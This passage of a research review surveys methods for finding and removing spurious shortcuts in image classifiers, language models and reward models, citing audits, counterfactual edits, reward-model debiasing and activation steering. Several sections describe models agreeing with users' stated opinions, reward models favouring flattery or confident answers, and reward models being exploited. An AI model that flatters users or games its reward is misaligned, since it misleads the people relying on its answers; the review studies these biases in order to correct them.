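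Among methods with the same access to labels, this raised average worst-group accuracy from 83.9% to 87.0%. The main comparison used published scores for the other methods, obtained under different conditions, so a 3-point gain is weak evidence of an advantage. The method doesn't need group labels on the training set but still needs them on the validation set. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also separates these two requirements, and lists JTT and last-layer retraining among the methods that need validation group labels. Some methods in its comparison infer groups without any group labels.

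### Searching a dataset before training

An engineer who doesn't know which spurious feature to look for can examine the data before training a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed a tool for this called G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing). It measures how well an attribute predicts the label and how easily a model could detect the attribute in the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it is both predictive and detectable. For example, the year an X-ray was taken might predict a diagnosis, but a model can't use the year unless something in the image reveals it.

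The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports tests on a set of medical images and a set of texts from health records. In the images, the attributes with the highest risk were image height, image width and year of collection. In the texts, which researchers use to study stigmatising language by doctors, clinical specialty was a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. Few people would list image height as a possible shortcut, so this kind of search can find problems that people would otherwise miss.

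The article also describes shortcuts in skin-cancer images. One model learned to associate doctors' skin markings with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives when markings were present. In another dataset, pictures from a cancer clinic often included a ruler for tracking a tumour's growth, while those from a general clinic usually did not. A model that relied on the ruler could miss a cancer in a patient's own smartphone photo.

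An audit can rank only attributes that somebody has recorded or can extract, so it could miss a ruler that nobody listed. A high ranking also doesn't prove that an attribute is spurious. If a tumour's diameter predicted cancer and was easy to see, it could score highly on both measures and still be a legitimate guide to the diagnosis. A doctor would have to decide which attributes the model should ignore.

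### Who supplies the distinction?

The balanced set for last-layer retraining contains equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, so an engineer could just as well use it to train a habitat classifier that ignores the bird. The judgement that the bird is what matters therefore comes from the person who chose the label and the groups, not from the method.

The other methods depend on people in less obvious ways. JTT doesn't use group labels to find exceptions, but it does use them to choose its settings. CFKD relies on a teacher to judge whether the true feature has changed. With generated backgrounds, someone has to decide to keep the object and replace everything else.

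In some cases, though, a few group labels and a new last layer are enough, because the network has already learned features that separate the bird from its surroundings and people only have to indicate which to use. These methods therefore mostly apply a distinction that people supplied to features that the network learned.

Zaazou and Thomas provide the best evidence that retraining can have a more general effect. They trained a network to ignore the backgrounds of vehicles, left trucks and motorbikes out of that training, and found that the benefit extended to tasks involving them. But people had still chosen backgrounds as the feature to ignore. A stronger test would train a network to ignore backgrounds and then measure whether it also relied less on a feature it was not trained to ignore, such as a watermark or a ruler.

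## Can shortcuts be removed from language models?

Last-layer retraining needs people to specify the core feature and supply a balanced set of examples. Both are harder for a language model. Its training text is too vast for anyone to sort into groups, and most of it has no labels, such as "waterbird", that could define those groups. One model is also used for many tasks with different core features. A person's gender is irrelevant to whether they are a lawyer, but a translator may need it to choose the right pronoun. Erasing gender from the model altogether would help it identify lawyers but harm its translations.

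Large training sets can help language models learn causal relations. Gui and Ji (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* that a random enough mixture of text can approximate a randomised experiment. But models also learn biased associations from the same text. Most attempts to remove these address one task at a time, usually one with a few possible answers.

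### Finding shortcuts in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. Their main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier has to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the second sentence contains "never".
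2. A program runs the code on the examples and keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. The program checks whether the classifier chooses that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the label falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern.
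5. Engineers use the confirmed patterns to define groups for retraining, so nobody has to label the groups by hand.

The second step produced ten patterns. The fourth confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, another small language model from the late 2010s, on six. In one of the strongest patterns in the data, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". This pattern multiplies the odds of a contradiction by about ten, but neither model relied on it, so a strong correlation in the data is not enough to show that a model uses it.

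Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the procedure on two collections of film reviews, where it found ten words or phrases per collection that predicted whether a review was positive. Thirteen of the twenty were common enough to test by editing, and none passed. This is the right result, because words like "awful" express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. An edit that removes "awful" but keeps the review negative must express the same opinion another way. In practice, what counts as spurious depends on the model used to check whether each edit preserves the correct answer. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved it.

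The confirmed patterns also helped repair the models. On HANS, a test set in which shared words are a misleading guide to whether one sentence follows from another, the best repair method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, where guessing gives 50%. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, last-layer retraining with the automatically defined groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reported 70.1% with groups that people labelled.

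Suppressing a pattern can also remove useful information. With another repair method, Ravuru and Srivastava compared their patterns with a simpler list of single words. With their patterns, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned any of eight demographic identities, but it missed more toxic comments that mentioned them.

The search can find only patterns that can be written as a line of code, which excludes topic, style and most shortcuts that depend on meaning. Many of the patterns it found in MNLI were already well known, so the language model that proposed them may have been trained on text describing them.

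A correlation's strength doesn't show whether it is spurious. In RewardBench2, a collection of good and bad answers to the same prompts, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicts which answer to a safety question is preferred. But this correlation may not be spurious, because a good answer to a dangerous request may need to be a refusal.

### Averaging over edited inputs

Someone who suspects a particular shortcut can reduce its influence without retraining the model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) edit each input to produce one version for every value of the shortcut, then average the model's predictions across the versions.

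Suppose a model has to decide from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal. In its training data, the two jobs are equally common, but 95% of attorneys are men and 95% of paralegals are women. Based only on the duties described in a new biography, the probability that the person is a paralegal is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies these odds by 19 if the person is a woman and divides them by 19 if the person is a man.

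| Version of the biography | Model's probability of "paralegal" | Equal weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a man | 7% | 50% | 41% |
| About a woman | 97% | 50% | 59% |
| Weighted average | – | 52% | 60% |

The original biography would have produced either 7% or 97%, depending on which gender it mentioned. Both averages are the same for either gender, but only the average with the best weights gives the 60% that the duties support.

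The best weight for a version is the share of training biographies with the same duties that had that gender. Here it is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59 for women. The proof that these weights are best applies the law of total probability. Let c be the relevant content, s the shortcut's value and y the label, with all probabilities taken from the training data. Then

Σₛ p(s | c) · p(y | c, s) = p(y | c)

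If the model has learned its training data perfectly, the second factor on the left is its prediction for version s. The right-hand side is the best prediction from the content alone. If the content and the shortcut are independent once the label is known, and only the link between shortcut and label changes, no predictor whose error is unaffected by that change can do better.

The weights for averaging the model's two predictions depend on the training data, and the predictions alone may not be enough to work them out. Suppose instead that 97.6% of the paralegals and 10.3% of the attorneys in training were women, and that the same duties suggested a paralegal with a probability of 75%. The model would again give 7% and 97% for the two versions, but the best average would now be 75%. Unlabelled biographies don't generally settle which case is true, because they don't show who is a paralegal.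 In the terms of the causal theorems, the weights are not identifiable without further assumptions.

Matton and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to weight each version by the probability that the language model gives to its text. This recovers the best weights if those probabilities match the training data and all the edits are equally natural. If the woman's version contained a clumsy phrase, for example, it would get too little weight. The other is to use equal weights. Under the same assumptions about the data, equal weights rank cases in the best possible order, but the resulting probabilities can be wrong. In the example, duties that suggest a paralegal with 90% probability would give an average of only 66%.

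A procedure called Select-CTTA weights the versions by their text probabilities only if changing the shortcut shifts the predictions substantially, no single version gets nearly all the weight, and the text probabilities imply the same link between shortcut and label as the predictions do. Otherwise it weights the versions equally.

To test the procedure, Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with between 1.5 and 12 billion weights. One task was to choose between attorney and paralegal. The other was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, with the user's stated opinion as the shortcut. The table gives the average AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

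| Task | Shortcut in the test data | Ordinary prediction | Select-CTTA | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | reversed | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths | as in training | 0.961 | 0.725 | 0.707 |
| Occupation | reversed | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | as in training | 0.988 | 0.921 | 0.958 |

The procedure removed most of the damage when the shortcut was reversed. It also removed the benefit when the shortcut still held, which lowered performance on the maths task by 0.236. The procedure discards the user's opinion even when the user is a good mathematician, whose opinion is useful evidence. Whoever names the shortcut therefore has to judge whether it will mislead the model in use.

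Fine-tuning only partly explains the maths shortcut. Models that had not been fine-tuned scored 0.113 when the users' opinions were mostly wrong, so they already tended to agree with the user. Select-CTTA raised this score to 0.609, but the corrected models classified only 56.5% of the solutions correctly, because removing a shortcut doesn't give a model a skill it lacks.

### Hiding names during training

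Gui and Ji remove a suspected shortcut from the training data. In their method, causality-aware post-training, a language model finds the events in a reasoning problem and replaces them with random capital letters. "Husbands set the alarm", for example, might become "A = 1". They fine-tune a model with 3 billion weights on the altered problems. They also alter new problems in the same way before the model answers them. The letters change from problem to problem, so the model can't learn to associate any of them with an answer.

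The method was tested on PrOntoQA, a collection of logic problems. In one version, the events were swapped so that the problems conflicted with common sense but kept the same logical structure.

| Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy on ordinary problems | Accuracy on problems that conflict with common sense |
|---|---|---|
| 100, original wording | 99.5% | 70.8% |
| 100, with letters | 87.5% | 82.5% |
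| 90% of the dataset, original wording | 100% | 74.0% |
| 90% of the dataset, with letters | 99.5% | 93.0% |

Training on far more examples with the original wording barely helped on the second kind of problem, while replacing the events with letters helped a lot. But with only 100 examples, the letters made the model worse at ordinary problems, where common sense had been useful.

The results on CLadder, the collection of causal reasoning problems, are less impressive. With 100 examples, replacing the events with letters raised accuracy on problems that conflict with common sense from 68.9% to 78.0%, but with most of the dataset it made almost no difference (94.6% against 95.7%). It also leaves other shortcuts in place, such as the surface cues that the random forest used.

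The method assumes that a language model can identify the events without bias and that the events' names are irrelevant to the answer. The second is the added assumption that any such method needs, and the researchers supply it themselves. Names are irrelevant by design in a logic puzzle, but a doctor who asks whether grapefruit interferes with a drug needs an answer about that drug.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains only on pairs of prompts that differ in gender or race but call for the same answer. Training a model with 4 billion weights for helpfulness alone made it more sensitive to these differences, and training on the pairs with an added invariance objective reduced the effect. Limiting the training to such pairs could still let the model use gender where it matters, but someone has to decide which prompts belong in the training set.

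### Correcting reward models

Companies often train chat models using a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Engineers fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, so it can learn spurious correlations from those choices. For example, if people usually prefer the longer answer, the reward model may score answers higher just for being longer.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to separate the wanted causes of people's choices from the unwanted ones. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and answer, and prove two results about recovering the wanted variables.

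The first result requires a measurable stand-in for the bias, such as the length of the answer. Hidden variables that depend on this measurement count as unwanted, and the rest count as wanted. If the text determines the hidden variables and the unwanted ones change enough with the measurement, unlimited data are enough to identify the wanted variables as a group, up to relabelling. But this definition may cover useful information. If longer answers tend to be more complete, completeness depends on length, so the method discards it too.

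The second result uses differences between the people who compare the answers, so the bias doesn't have to be measured. Suppose one person's choices depend on accuracy, clarity and length, and another's on accuracy, clarity and politeness. The method keeps only accuracy and clarity, which both people use. The proof assumes that each person's score is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, that the weights and variables vary enough, that everyone uses all the wanted variables, and that no unwanted variable influences everyone. The method can't distinguish flattery from quality if everyone prefers flattery, and it discards accuracy if one person ignores it.

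The two experiments on text covered only the first case. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied the better answer in training but not in testing. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour in training and negative ones mentioned size, and the researchers varied this link in testing. The table gives each model's accuracy under the least favourable test conditions.

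| Reward model | Agreement with the user | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the wanted variables only | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The improvement is clear, but the corrected models were still only 11 to 14 points better than random scores. They also used small, older language models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a modern reward model.

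*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases without a list of categories. It trains a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another, such as a particular opening phrase. A program then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the first answer's score rises and the second's falls, the reward model evidently responds to the feature. For one reward model, training the language model on these test results raised the share of its proposals that passed both tests from 32% to 48%.

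He and colleagues then collect the features that appear unrelated to quality, add them to worse answers, and train the reward model to keep preferring the better answers. This is close to removing shortcuts that nobody named, although choosing which features to remove still depends on a judgement about quality. They report that the method made reward models harder to exploit and largely preserved their general accuracy.

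Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights using a reward that penalised length. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy. One likely reason is that the penalty discouraged phrases that express doubt, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

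Lamparth and colleagues also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot reliably detect this problem, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, different language models train against the same reward model, which is tested on the same answers. The test scores are therefore identical, but training improves one language model and gives another a new bias. To distinguish these outcomes, testers have to examine the language model's answers after training and measure features other than the one they tried to remove. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported all the necessary evidence.

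### Using the model's internal states

Other methods work on a model's internal activity. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took the average internal state of a reward model for long correct answers and subtracted the average for short ones. Rescaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that stands for length. They then removed this direction from each internal state h:

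h′ = h − (p · h) p

This reduced biases about length, expressions of doubt and the order of the answers, without significantly lowering general accuracy. It did not work well for sycophancy (a preference for agreeing with the user) or a preference for the style of particular language models. These last two biases may not correspond to any single direction.

The method also preserved some useful information. After the researchers removed the direction for doubt, the reward models still preferred a direct answer on questions they had originally ranked correctly and a hesitant one on those they had ranked incorrectly.

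People had to name each bias before Fein and colleagues could look for its direction. The method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which adjusts individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with a chosen feature, also requires people to name the bias first.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, developed a correction that does not require anyone to name the shortcut feature. They chose 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant to the diagnosis, and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a patient's hospital records showed each one. Changing only the stated gender altered the answer in 25.1% of cases.

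The method compares the model's preference between "yes" and "no" at an early and a late layer, then applies one of three rules:

- If the two layers favour the same answer and the preference has grown enough, it pushes the final answer further in that direction.
- If both favour "yes" but the preference has grown little, it pushes towards "no".
- In all other cases, it leaves the answer alone.

The push changes only the final scores for "yes" and "no", so the method reads the internal states but does not alter them.

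The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. The share of cases in which gender changed the answer fell to 21.5%. It fell most for hypertension, from 53.5% to 38.0%, but rose for two diseases. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender was changed, compared with 4.9% of those that remained. A uniform push towards the correct answer fixed both kinds at similar rates, so the difference is not just because the first kind is easier to fix.

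This is good evidence that a correction can reduce reliance on a feature that nobody specified. But most of the reliance on gender remained, and the engineer needs labelled records to choose the strength of the push. On another dataset, about drug use, weak pushes introduced more errors than they corrected. The test also can't show how the correction affects useful context, because gender was supposed to be irrelevant to all 16 diseases. A fuller test would include diseases for which gender matters.

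### A test with undisclosed shortcuts

None of these experiments fully tests whether a method can remove shortcuts that nobody has named. For most methods, the researchers specify the shortcut or a rule that covers it. The methods that search for shortcuts have mainly found known biases. The researchers who tested the hospital method knew that they would change the patient's gender.

A decisive test would need two teams. The first would train a language model on several tasks and plant a different shortcut in each. Some shortcuts would be surface patterns, such as a punctuation habit, and others would depend on meaning, such as the topic of an example. Each shortcut would match the label in about 95% of the training examples, leaving some counterexamples. The shortcuts would have to be new, so that no language model could have read about them.

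The second team would receive the model, its training data and a description of each task, but no information about the shortcuts or how the test data would differ. It would apply its method once and return the result. The first team would then reverse some of the planted correlations, leave others unchanged, and measure worst-group accuracy in both cases. It would also include tasks in which a planted feature is relevant, to detect methods that simply discard information. If the model were a reward model, the first team would use it to train a language model and check that model's answers for new biases, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend.

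The test would compare the method's scores with those of two other models, one with no correction and one trained on data without the planted correlations. A successful method would close most of the gap between these two models when a correlation is reversed, and lose little performance where the feature is relevant. If it succeeded only on surface patterns, it would be a useful search tool but not a general way to separate real structure from accident. If it also succeeded on the other planted correlations, it would have done so without people listing the shortcuts, though they would still have defined the tasks.
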